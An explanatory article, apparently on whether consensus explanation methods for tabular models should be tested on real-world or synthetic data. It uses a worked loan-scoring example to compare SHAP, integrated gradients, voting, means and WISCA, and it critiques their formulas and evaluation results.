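# Should consensus explanation methods be validated on real-world data rather than benchmark tables?

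## Feature attributions, disagreement and the data used for testing

Several tools can work out which inputs drove a machine-learning model's prediction, but two tools often give different answers for the same prediction. A consensus explanation method merges these answers into one. Most researchers who propose such methods have tested them on either an invented table, for which they wrote the rule linking inputs to outcome themselves, or a small public table that many other papers also use. Neither looks much like the records that a bank or a hospital works with, and researchers differ on how much that matters.

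### A loan model and its explanations

A tabular model makes predictions from a table in which each row is one case and each column is one feature of that case. Take a lender that wants to score the risk that an applicant will default. The table has four features: yearly income and existing debt (both in thousands of euros), years in the current job, and missed payments over the past year. Suppose the model is a plain formula:

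risk score = 30 − 0.2 × income + 0.5 × debt − 1 × years in job + 4 × missed payments

The average applicant earns 40, owes 10, has five years in the job and one missed payment, and scores 26. Another applicant earns 30, owes 30, has two years in the job and two missed payments, and scores 45. A feature attribution is a set of numbers, one for each input feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to the model's output, here the score of 45. An explainer is a method that produces feature attributions.

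The explainer SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides the gap between this prediction and the average prediction among the features. It reveals the applicant's features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages those changes over every possible order. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so debt gets 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 10. The four SHAP values add up to 19, the gap between 26 and 45.

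Integrated gradients also divides a gap, but measures it from a baseline input that the user chooses. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the slope of the model's output for each feature along the way, and multiplies that average by the feature's total change. For images, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a black picture as the baseline. A loan table has no obvious equivalent. The table below uses a row of zeros and also shows the plain gradient, which is the slope of the output for each feature and, in a linear model, equals the feature's weight.

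| Feature | Applicant | Average | Plain gradient | SHAP value | Integrated gradients from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | −0.2 | +2 | −6 |
| Debt | 30 | 10 | +0.5 | +10 | +15 |
| Years in job | 2 | 5 | −1 | +3 | −2 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | +4 | +4 | +8 |

None of these columns contains a mistake. An income of 30 raises the risk score by 2 compared with the average applicant and lowers it by 6 compared with someone who has no income. If the lender had used the average applicant as the baseline, integrated gradients would have matched SHAP exactly. The plain gradient depends on units. If the lender measured debt in tens of thousands of euros, debt's weight would rise from 0.5 to 5, moving it from third place to first.

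LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) generates many altered copies of the case, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. They describe how the model being explained behaves near that case and may be wrong elsewhere.

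SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients each explain one prediction at a time, which makes them local explainers in the terminology of *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021). Global explainers cover the model as a whole. Permutation importance is a global method that shuffles the values in one column and measures how much the model's performance drops. Impurity-based importance, also global, applies to random forests, which combine many decision trees. It adds up how much the splits on a feature reduce the mixture of outcomes within the branches, averaged over the trees. *WISCA* (Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés, 2025), a consensus method for tabular data, combines global scores like these two with local ones.

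SHAP and integrated gradients can give different attributions for a non-linear model even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function min(x₁, x₂). For example, a lender might grant the smaller of the amounts supported by an applicant's income and collateral. If income supports 1 and collateral supports 3, the loan is 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes the whole loan to income, because income sets the limit. The Shapley calculation behind SHAP attributes half to each, because raising either one alone from zero would leave the loan at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

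Other disagreements seem to arise because one method is misleading. *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, by the maintainers of the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, describes an example in which impurity-based importance gives a very large score to a column of random numbers. The maintainers attribute this to a bias towards columns with many distinct values and to the use of training data, and they compute permutation importance on held-out data as an alternative. The impurity-based ranking would mislead anyone who wants to know which features help to predict new cases.

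### Measuring the disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, which they first circulated in 2022. They first asked data scientists what counts as a disagreement, then turned the answers into measures.

Top-k feature agreement is the share of the k most important features that two explanations have in common, where importance means the size of the attribution regardless of its sign. In the loan example with k = 2, the top features are debt and missed payments for both SHAP and integrated gradients, so their agreement is 1. The top two for the plain gradient are missed payments and years in job, so its agreement with each of the other methods is 0.5. At k = 3, the agreement between SHAP and integrated gradients drops to two thirds, because the third feature is years in job for SHAP and income for integrated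 gradients.

Rank correlation compares the whole ordering. It is 1 when two explanations order the features identically and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. For n features without ties, Spearman's version is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Between SHAP and integrated gradients only income and years in job swap places, so the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Between SHAP and the plain gradient it is 0.4, and between integrated gradients and the plain gradient it is exactly 0.

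Both measures ignore whether a feature counts for or against the applicant, which a loan officer would care about. SHAP and integrated gradients give opposite signs to income and to years in job, so income counts against the applicant in one explanation and in their favour in the other. Krishna and colleagues therefore also measure sign agreement, which is only 0.5 across all four features in this example.

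They applied their measures to six explainers, using six predictive models and four datasets. The explainers were LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates SHAP values by regression), and four gradient-based methods, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Two of the datasets are tables. COMPAS covers 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each and a high- or low-risk label from a commercial scoring algorithm of the same name. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, with twenty features each. The third dataset consists of news sentences, and the fourth of photographs.

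For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants. Top-5 feature agreement looked better, partly because the table has only seven features. Any two lists of five must share at least three, so the measure cannot fall below 0.6, and two random lists would score about 0.71 on average. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, possibly because it has more features to rank. Disagreement for the neural network was also similar to or stronger than that for logistic regression, a much simpler model.

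Outside tabular data, agreement between explainers varied widely. On news sentences, most pairs of explainers put fewer than a tenth of the top features in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when both scored whole patches of the image, while integrated gradients and another gradient method, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The amount of disagreement therefore depends heavily on what counts as a feature, and a single figure for how often explainers disagree would not mean much.

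In the study's interviews, 84% of participants said they had run into disagreement between explanations in their work. A separate online study showed pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to 25 people, roughly half from universities and half from three companies. In 68% of their responses, they judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When participants had to say which explanation they would rely on, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value in only 7.0%. Their reasons often had little to do with the particular prediction. A third of the reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent its paper was, and about another third concerned which explanation fitted the participant's intuition. Some participants regarded LIME and SHAP as the right tools for tabular data.

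Nineteen of the participants also described their daily work, and 14 of them had encountered disagreement between explanations in it. Of those, seven relied on a personal rule of thumb, five had no way of settling the matter, and two proposed measuring how closely each explanation matched the model. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate for the profession, but it makes a widely accepted procedure seem unlikely. Among participants who declined to choose between the two explanations, one suggestion was to combine them. A consensus function does this with a rule, such as an average or a vote, that merges the attributions of several explainers, or of several models, into one.

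### Synthetic, benchmark and operational data

Krishna and colleagues describe all four of their datasets as real-world. Banegas-Luna and colleagues tested WISCA on three public tables, which they list under the heading "Real datasets" but call toy datasets in the text below. Both descriptions are fair, so the usual contrast between "real-world data" and "benchmarks" involves three categories rather than two.

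Synthetic data is an invented table whose target, the column the model has to predict, is calculated from chosen features by a known rule. One of the six tables that Banegas-Luna and colleagues built has 20 columns of random numbers between 0 and 1. The target is 0 if the second column times the third, divided by the ninth, is smaller than the seventeenth, and 1 otherwise. The other 16 columns are noise, so a good explanation should rank them as the least important.

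Public benchmark data is a table from a public repository that many papers reuse. Usually somebody collected the data in the real world and then cleaned it. In German Credit, a typical example, the applicants were real people, but researchers download a fixed table of 1,000 rows and twenty columns.

Operational data is a table as an organisation holds and uses it. The lender's table might list the same applicant twice, record an unknown income as 999, and change its definition of a missed payment halfway through. It might also include a column for reminder letters that staff fill in only after a customer has stopped paying, which reveals the outcome the model is meant to predict. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that real-world data often differs significantly from the data developers use to validate their models.

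"Real data" covers both benchmark and operational data, so an argument for testing on real data can mean two different things. A researcher who moves from a synthetic table to German Credit gets columns that relate to each other as they do among actual borrowers, but loses the known rule. The researcher still has not dealt with the duplicates, the codes or the reminder letters.

### What an explanation can be right about

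An explanation can be tested against at least three things: the rule that generated the data, the behaviour of the model, and causes in the world. It can match one of these and not another. Suppose that in the lender's data, default depends on debt and missed payments, but the model has learned to rely on postcode because people with large debts cluster in certain districts. An explainer that ranks postcode first describes the model correctly but not the rule. Whether paying off an applicant's debt would prevent a default is a question about causes, and the lender cannot answer it from the model or its accuracy.

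Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the model. Bodria and colleagues describe a common way to test it: remove the features that an explainer rates as important and measure how far the model's performance falls. They rightly treat experiments on synthetic data with a known answer as a separate kind of test. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher (2018) points out that a variable can be important to one well-performing model and unimportant to another. The rule that generated the data therefore does not determine which features a given model relies on, even if the model performs well.

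Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class. The explanation was useful because it exposed how bad the basis for the model's predictions was, but it would be absurd as an account of how Christians and atheists differ.

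Krishna and colleagues used a version of COMPAS in which the label is the commercial algorithm's risk score. A faithful explanation of their neural network therefore describes a model of another algorithm's output, and may have little to do with why people reoffend.

The choice of target also affects what a poor test result means. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the explainer's errors from the model's errors or from side effects of altering the data. Synthetic tables do not entirely remove this problem, because if a model has failed to learn the rule, a faithful explainer will report features outside the rule and score worse for it. On their public tables, Banegas-Luna and colleagues judged the merged explanations by whether the top features made medical, chemical or practical sense. This compares the explanations with knowledge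 about the world but does not establish what the model was doing.

### Three views on testing

People who favour testing on data with a known rule argue that otherwise no one can check whether an explanation found the right features. Banegas-Luna and colleagues give this as their main reason for using synthetic tables.

The argument for real data is that benchmark tables made of independent, random columns lack the overlapping features, missing values and odd codes that occur in practice. A method could therefore do well on these tables and still fail on a bank's data. Banegas-Luna and colleagues themselves list tests on more real-world datasets as future work, and write that people would have to validate those explanations because nobody knows the true importance of the features.

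A more sceptical view is that agreement between explainers should not count as evidence of correctness, whatever data they are tested on. Explainers that rely on the same assumption can make the same error, and merging their attributions will not remove it. On this view, the merged attribution needs the same checking as the attributions that went into it.

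## How consensus functions combine explanations

The simplest consensus functions combine a feature's attributions from several explainers into one number. Banegas-Luna and colleagues compared WISCA with five of them: three kinds of mean, a vote and an average of ranks. For the loan applicant above, these five functions do not all rank the same feature first.

### Means, votes and ranks

For a feature with attributions x₁ to xₙ from n explainers, the three means are:

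arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

geometric mean = nth root of (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)

Voting and average rank use only the order of the attributions, so both sort each explainer's features from highest attribution to lowest. Voting counts how many explainers have a feature in their top N. Average rank takes the mean of a feature's positions across explainers, so a lower number means a more important feature. The table shows the results of all five functions for the applicant, with N = 2.

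| Feature | SHAP | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | Top-2 votes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | −6 | −0.2 | −1.40 | −0.64 | 1.34 | 0 | 3.67 |
| Debt | 10 | 15 | 0.5 | 8.50 | 1.38 | 4.22 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Years in job | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0.00 | −2.57 | 1.82 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Missed payments | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.33 | 4.80 | 5.04 | 3 | 1.67 |

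Debt ranks first under the arithmetic mean and average rank, while missed payments rank first under the harmonic and geometric means. Voting ends in a tie. If a lender has to name the main reason for the applicant's score, the answer would depend on the consensus function, just as it previously depended on the explainer.

Negative attributions cause many of the problems with averaging. The three attributions for years in job are 3, −2 and −1, so their arithmetic mean is 0, the same as for a feature that got 0 from every explainer. The harmonic mean is −2.57, which is lower than all three attributions, so it hardly works as an average. The geometric mean is positive because the two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. With an even number of explainers, the product can be negative and have no real root.

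Sorting from highest to lowest also puts large negative attributions at the bottom. Income ranks last under integrated gradients because its attribution is −6, although only debt and missed payments have attributions with larger absolute values. If the lender sorted by absolute value instead, debt and missed payments would tie with an average rank of 1.67.

Banegas-Luna and colleagues acknowledge that the harmonic and geometric means cannot handle zeros or negative values. The harmonic mean also stays close to the smallest number, so the plain gradient's 0.5 pulls debt down to 1.38 despite attributions of 10 and 15 from the other explainers. They instead fault the harmonic mean for counting a feature less the higher its attributions are, which is wrong because the harmonic mean of positive numbers rises whenever one of them rises. Their alternative formula for the geometric mean, the square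 root of the product of the arithmetic and harmonic means, holds in general only for two values. For debt, which has three, it gives 3.43 instead of 4.22.

Zeros and ties are common too, because permutation importance often gives 0 to many features at once. Suppose the lender replaces the plain gradient with an explainer that gives 4 to missed payments and 0 to everything else. Computing the harmonic mean now requires dividing by zero for three of the four features. The geometric mean drops to 0 for those three, including debt, to which both other explainers give their highest attribution.

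Average rank has a different problem with the same column. Income, debt and years in job tie for places two to four, and the software has to put them in some order. If it puts debt second, debt has an average rank of 1.33, ahead of missed payments at 1.67. If it puts debt third, the two features tie, and if it puts debt fourth, debt falls behind with an average rank of 2. The top feature therefore depends on an arbitrary sorting detail. Voting has the same weakness, since the second vote goes to whichever tied feature the software lists first.

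The choice of N also matters. With N = 4, every feature of the loan table would get three votes. Banegas-Luna and colleagues set N to 5, and note that they could do so because they knew how many features each synthetic rule used, which a lender would not know. Their version of voting also counts each local explanation separately, so on a table of 2,000 rows LIME contributes 2,000 sets of votes and permutation importance contributes one.

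The arithmetic mean works with zeros and avoids ties, but it depends on each explainer's scale. SHAP values for the loan model are in risk points, whereas permutation importance might be a 0.03 drop in accuracy, which would barely affect the average. The harmonic and geometric means are also sensitive to units, but in a different way. If the lender measured debt in tens of thousands of euros, debt would move above missed payments under both.

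### How WISCA works

WISCA (Weighted Scaled Consensus Attributions) appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in a journal in April 2026. The two versions differ in a few formulas. The account below follows the journal version unless it mentions the preprint.

The method merges up to six explainers: permutation importance, impurity-based importance, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations. Counterfactual explanations identify changes to a case that would alter its prediction, and the DiCE software package turns these changes into a score for each feature. Integrated gradients needs a differentiable model, so Banegas-Luna and colleagues use it only for neural networks.

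Impurity-based importance needs a random forest, but WISCA is also applied to models that contain no trees, such as k-nearest neighbours (KNN), which predicts from the most similar known cases. For these models, the impurity scores must come from a separate forest, so part of the consensus describes a different model from the one the user wants to understand.

The calculation has three steps. The first puts every explainer on a common scale with min–max scaling, where a is an attribution and the sign is 1 or −1:

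scaled attribution = sign of a × (a − lowest attribution) / (highest attribution − lowest attribution)

The second step reduces each local explainer to one value per feature. For each of the N rows, WISCA multiplies the scaled attribution by a weight that reflects how reliable the prediction is, and then averages the results over all rows. Global explainers already have one value per feature and skip this step. The weight for classification, where p is the probability that the model assigns to a class, is:

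weight = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

For regression, where y is the true value and ŷ the predicted one, it is:

weight = e^(−α × |y − ŷ|), with α = 0.5

The third step averages the K explainers:

WISCA score of a feature = (sum of the K explainers' values for that feature) / K

The division by N in the second step is meant to give global and local explainers equal weight. Without it, a local explainer would contribute thousands of numbers for each feature and a global one just a single number.

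For a single loan applicant, the reliability weight is the same for all three explainers and cannot affect the order of the features, so the table below leaves it out.

| Feature | SHAP, scaled | Integrated gradients, scaled | Plain gradient, scaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Debt | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Years in job | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Missed payments | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.64 |

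The order is the same as with the plain arithmetic mean, but debt's lead is smaller because the plain gradient now counts as much as the other two explainers.

### Problems with min–max scaling

The average happens to hide a mistake in the integrated gradients column. Before scaling, income had an attribution of −6 and years in job had −2. After scaling, income has 0 and years in job has −0.19, so income looks irrelevant and years in job does not, even though income had the stronger negative effect.

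Suppose three features have attributions of 0.6, 0 and −0.6. The first and third matter equally, in opposite directions, and the second does not matter. The method in the preprint by Banegas-Luna and colleagues scales attributions to a range of 0 to 1, which removes the sign. The scaled values are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the third feature ranks below the irrelevant second one.

The journal version multiplies each scaled value by the attribution's sign, but this does not solve the problem. Min–max scaling always turns the lowest attribution into 0, and multiplying 0 by −1 still gives 0. The irrelevant feature gets either 0.5 or −0.5, because the definition allows only 1 and −1 as signs and an attribution of 0 has neither. The formula also creates a jump around zero, where a second attribution of 0.01 would become 0.51 and one of −0.01 would become −0.49.

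Averaging over many rows does not necessarily help. Suppose a second row has attributions of −0.6, 0 and 0.6. The preprint's formula then gives all three features an average of 0.5, so the irrelevant one can't be distinguished from the others.

A simple remedy is to take absolute values before scaling, which gives 1, 0 and 1, and to restore the signs afterwards if the user needs them. Neither version's formulas include absolute values. The software may differ from the formulas, however. Banegas-Luna and colleagues report a "very negative attribution" for one feature of their bike-rental data, although the preprint's formulas cannot produce a negative score. A developer who builds WISCA from the published formulas could therefore get a different method from the one the team tested.

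Extreme scores can also distort the consensus. Suppose a clerk types the applicant's debt as 3,000 instead of 30. The SHAP value for debt rises from 10 to 1,495, and the scaled value for missed payments falls from 0.25 to about 0.001. Integrated gradients changes in the same way. The plain gradient stays the same because it is the model's weights, so it almost alone determines the order of the remaining features. The formulas also don't specify whether the lowest and highest attributions come from one row or the whole table. If they come from the whole table, one typing error would compress the scaled attributions of every other applicant.

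Min–max scaling can also exaggerate small differences. If an explainer gives four features the nearly equal attributions 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, scaling changes the last to 1 and the others to 0. If all four attributions were equal, the formula would divide zero by zero.

These faults do not affect every explainer equally. Impurity-based importance is never negative, so scaling preserves its order. This may be one reason WISCA scored well on its synthetic tables despite the flaw in its formula.

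### Weights for certainty and error

The classification weight is 0 at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 0 or p = 1. Above p = 0.5, it rises slowly at first, to 0.04 at 0.6 and 0.25 at 0.75, then reaches 0.64 at 0.9 and 0.96 at 0.99. Banegas-Luna and colleagues reason that a prediction with a probability of 0.5 is a random decision, so its explanation deserves no attention.

Because p differs between rows, the weight can change the order of the features. Suppose one prediction has p = 0.99 and an explanation that gives debt 1 and income 0, while another has p = 0.6 and an explanation that gives debt 0 and income 1. A plain average gives each feature 0.5, while the weighted average gives debt 0.48 and income 0.02.

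This may not be an improvement. A model can arrive at 0.5 because a large debt and a high income offset each other, and explaining that prediction would be quite informative. Explanations for borderline applicants receive almost no weight, even though their scores may also be the ones a loan officer most needs to understand.

The weight also undermines the equal treatment of global and local explainers, because it applies only to the local ones. If every prediction had p = 0.75, the contribution of SHAP or LIME would shrink to a quarter, while permutation importance would keep its full value. The consensus therefore depends more on the global explainers when the model is less certain.

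With more than two classes, a probability of 0.5 for the predicted class is no longer the point of greatest uncertainty. One of the synthetic tables has six classes. If a model spreads its probability evenly over all six, the predicted class has a probability of 1/6 and the weight is 0.44. A prediction that gives one class 0.5 and divides the rest among the other five is less uncertain, but its weight is 0.

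Banegas-Luna and colleagues point out that confident predictions get full weight even when they are wrong, and they suggest making correct predictions contribute more. That would make sense for someone who wants to learn about the world, but it would make the consensus less useful for understanding how the model works, since wrong predictions are as much a part of the model's behaviour as correct ones.

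The WISCA paper also considers other weight functions. It describes one, |2p − 1|², as nearly identical to the chosen weight, but they are the same function written differently. Another, (1 + cos(πp))/2, is supposed to be lowest at p = 0.5, but as printed it falls steadily from 1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1. Replacing πp with 2πp would correct it. The error does not affect WISCA, which does not use the cosine.

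The regression weight depends on the units of the target. Suppose a lender predicts the loss on a loan and is wrong by 400 euros. If the target is in thousands of euros, the weight is e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. If it is in euros, the weight is e^(−200), which is practically zero, so the local explainers contribute almost nothing to the consensus. This problem does not appear in the synthetic regression tables because their targets span only a few units. On other data, the user would have to rescale the target or choose a different α.

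This weight also requires the true value, so a lender can calculate the weight for past loans but not for a new applicant, whose outcome nobody knows yet. The regression version of WISCA can therefore summarise a model's behaviour on old cases, but it cannot weight explanations of new decisions.

### Weighting by model accuracy

An earlier version of the method used the accuracy of the whole model as an additional weight. Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023), in *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, multiplied every scaled attribution by:

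α = 4(AUC² − AUC) + 1

This α is unrelated to the one in WISCA's regression weight. AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for random guesses. Local explanations also had a weight for the probability of each prediction, computed with the same function that WISCA uses.

In their 2023 paper, Banegas-Luna and colleagues tested the method on four synthetic tables. On the fourth, the new function found all four relevant features for the KNN model, but the arithmetic mean did not. They credit this to the penalty for the model's low accuracy. The penalty cannot be the reason, because it multiplies all of the model's attributions by the same number, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The new function also scaled the attributions and balanced local against global explainers, and either of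 these changes could have reordered the features.

The penalty is also unsuitable for this table, which poses a regression problem. The paper's text gives the model's accuracy as an AUC of 0.517, but its results table lists the same number as R², the share of the variation in the target that a model explains. A model that explains about half of the variation is much better than guessing, yet the formula would give it a weight of about 0.001. The KNN model for the third table had a lower R² of 0.395 and would get a weight of 0.044, roughly 38 times as much.

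WISCA no longer includes this factor. A weight for accuracy can change the result only when a consensus combines several models, because each model then has a different weight. The Weighted Importance Score and Frequency Count, or WISFC, does combine several models. *Synthesizing Explainability Across Multiple ML Models for Structured Data* (2025) defines it with two numbers for each feature:

importance score = sum over models of (model's weight × feature's rank or scaled score in that model)

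frequency = share of models that have the feature in their top k

The weights can be equal or depend on performance through a softmax function, which divides each model's e^performance by the sum of these values over all models. For accuracies between 0 and 1, performance has only a small effect on the weights, although the paper describes the effect as exponential. For example, two models with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.75 would get weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

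The top-3 frequency shows whether a feature's good average rank comes from many models or only a few. In the paper's example, blood pressure ranks 1, 2, 4, 1 and 3 in five models, for an average of 2.2, and cholesterol ranks 1, 8, 2, 15 and 1, for an average of 5.4. The paper gives their top-3 frequencies as 1.0 and 0.8, but the correct values are 0.8 and 0.6.

A user can set thresholds for importance and frequency, sort by importance and use frequency to break ties, or multiply the two. If importance is an average rank, where lower is better, the user has to invert the ranks before multiplying. Otherwise, a feature that never reaches the top k would score 0, the best possible result.

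### Weighting explainers by quality or agreement

WISCA gives every explainer the same weight in its final average. Several other methods are designed to identify the better explainers and give them more influence.

In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) score LIME, SHAP and a rule-based explainer called Anchor for each prediction on complexity, faithfulness, and stability when noise is added to the training data. A decision-making procedure called TOPSIS then compares each explainer with a hypothetical ideal, which has the best score on every measure, and a hypothetical worst, which has the worst score on every measure. An explainer's weight is its distance from the worst, divided by the sum of its distances from the worst and the ideal.

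The merged ranking scores each feature by adding up its weighted values of 1/rank² across the explainers, so first place is worth 1, second place a quarter and third place a ninth. First place therefore counts for much more than it does when ranks are averaged. In the loan example, debt and missed payments tied when the lender sorted by size and averaged the ranks. With equal weights for the three explainers, the 1/rank² formula gives debt 2.11 and missed payments 1.5, because debt comes first twice.

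Chatterjee and colleagues compared the merged ranking with the individual explainers on five public datasets, using five or ten rows from each. Their main aim was for the merged ranking not to be the worst on any measure. When they merged the rankings with TOPSIS, SHAP was more stable than the merged ranking on all five datasets and more faithful on three, although the samples are too small to settle which is more faithful. The merged ranking beat SHAP on complexity every time. However, the complexity measure uses only the set of ranks, which is always 1 to 10 when ten features are ranked without ties. Scores can therefore differ only when there are ties, so a better score is weak evidence of a simpler explanation.

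In *Meta-Explainers*, Bello, Amador and colleagues (2025) also evaluate explanations before merging them, but they keep more than one type in the result. Their method generates, groups, evaluates and aggregates explanations, then displays the outcome. A loan applicant might see both which features raised the score and a change that would have led to approval. WISCA reduces both kinds of information to a single score. Bello and colleagues report that their method produced better explanations than individual explainers and earlier ensembles on a set of handwritten digits and a breast cancer table.

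*AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) converts attributions to ranks, measures the agreement between each pair of explainers, and weights each explainer by its average agreement with the others. The researchers preferred a measure of agreement that checks whether cases with similar attributions under one explainer also have similar attributions under another. They also tested simpler measures, including rank correlation.

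For the loan applicant, the rank correlations from the previous section give an average agreement of 0.6 for SHAP, 0.4 for integrated gradients and 0.2 for the plain gradient. Using these averages as weights improves debt's average rank from 1.67 to 1.33 and worsens missed payments' from 1.67 to 1.83. Debt now ranks first because the plain gradient, the only explainer that favoured missed payments, has the lowest weight. Its disagreement with the other two does not prove that it was wrong. AGREE also ranks tied features at random, so two runs on the same attributions can produce different results.

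Pirie and colleagues tested AGREE on eight datasets by using the merged attributions as feature weights in a KNN model and measuring how well it predicted. For local explanations, AGREE matched or beat the plain average rank on seven of the eight. For global explanations, it brought no significant improvement. The test measures whether the highly ranked features help KNN predict, not whether the original neural network relied on them.

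Pirie (2025), in *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, later replaced agreement with robustness, because agreement reflected the quality of an explanation only indirectly. Each explainer's weight now depends on whether its attributions change in step with a case as the case moves gradually towards another of the same class. In a test of faithfulness, this weighted average and the plain mean performed best, ahead of the median and of choosing the most robust explanation. The two averages performed similarly when the explainers were equally robust, because a weighted average with equal weights is a plain mean.

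## The case for data with a known rule

Suppose a consensus method ranks years in the current job above missed payments. On the lender's own records, nobody can easily tell whether the ranking is a mistake. The method may be wrong, the model may rely on something unexpected, or borrowers may not behave as the lender assumed. If the lender had calculated the outcome from debt and missed payments alone, and the model had learned that rule, the ranking would clearly be wrong.

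Real data rarely come with a known correct explanation, so researchers use substitutes, such as removing a feature and measuring how far the model's performance falls. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that found more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations. It also cites several studies in which widely used metrics proved unreliable. Experts can judge explanations too, but they may approve of one simply because it matches what they already believe.

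A known answer can also expose errors that nobody suspected. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested DeepLIFT, which explains a neural network's output by comparing its activations with those for a baseline input. They built a classifier in which some features add the same amount to every class's score. These features cannot change the predicted probabilities, so their correct attribution is zero. The version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9 on a measure where 0 is perfect. The error disappeared when the researchers applied DeepLIFT to the raw class scores and added a normalisation step that its inventors recommend. On a bank's data, where the correct attributions are unknown, a user might have concluded that the irrelevant features were important.

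### The WISCA experiment

Banegas-Luna and colleagues tested WISCA on six synthetic tables with 1,000 to 2,500 rows and 10 to 75 columns. Every column contains independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The target depends on three or four columns and the others are noise. The second table, for example, has 75 columns and this rule, where F55 is the 55th column:

target = 0 if F55³ + F5² − F25 < 0, otherwise 1

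The third table has 60 columns and a numerical target:

target = sin(F60) + cos(F58) + tanh(F56) + F1

The team used six types of model: linear or logistic regression, k-nearest neighbours, random forests, gradient-boosted trees, support vector machines and neural networks. They trained each type ten times on each table with SIBILA, a tool that automates building interpretable models, and explained only the most accurate version. This gave 36 combinations of model and table. For each, they merged the attributions from the explainers described in the previous section.

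Two of the tables have fewer classes than intended. The fifth should have three, based on the value of 2 × F7 + F3/3 + F4 − F10. The first class requires a value below −4, but the lowest possible value is −1, so only two classes can occur. In the sixth table, only three of the six classes can occur under the printed thresholds.

### How the hit rate works

To score an explanation, the team ranked the features from highest to lowest attribution and calculated a hit rate between 0 and 1. For a rule with N features, it is:

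hit rate = (sum of 1/rank for the rule's features) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

A noise column lowers the hit rate far more when it ranks first than when it ranks third. With three features in the rule, the denominator is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. If the noise column ranks third, the features rank 1, 2 and 4, and the hit rate is 1.75/1.83, or 0.95. If it ranks first, the features rank 2, 3 and 4, and the hit rate falls to 1.08/1.83, or 0.59.

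The formula Banegas-Luna and colleagues printed counts only the top N ranks, which would give 0.82 and 0.45 for these examples. It cannot produce some of the scores they report, such as a median of 0.067 for the harmonic mean, so they presumably counted the whole ranking.

The hit rate is lenient towards an explanation that misses one feature. On a table with 30 columns and four features in the rule, an explanation that ranks three of them at the top and the fourth in last place still scores 0.90. The order of the rule's features makes no difference either, as long as they all rank above the noise. In the sixth table, the classes depend on this value:

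X = 13 × F27 − F22 + F16² − 1.5 × F12

F27 accounts for about 97.5% of the variation in X because its weight is so large. An explanation could rank it fourth, behind three features that hardly matter, and still get a perfect score.

### Results for WISCA and its competitors

| Consensus function | Mean hit rate | Median hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| WISCA | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Voting | 0.956 | 1.000 |
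| Arithmetic mean | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| Average rank | 0.674 | 0.716 |
| Geometric mean | 0.408 | 0.556 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.218 | 0.067 |

WISCA had the highest mean, but voting and the arithmetic mean also found the whole rule in at least half of the cases. The difference between WISCA and voting was not statistically significant (p = 0.053), which Banegas-Luna and colleagues attribute to a ceiling effect, since both functions often reached the maximum score. WISCA scored significantly higher than the other four functions, although the tests treat the 36 results as independent when they come from only six tables.

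Ordering the columns at random would give an average hit rate of about 0.28 across the six tables, so the harmonic mean did no better than chance. This is unsurprising because it cannot handle zeros or negative attributions.

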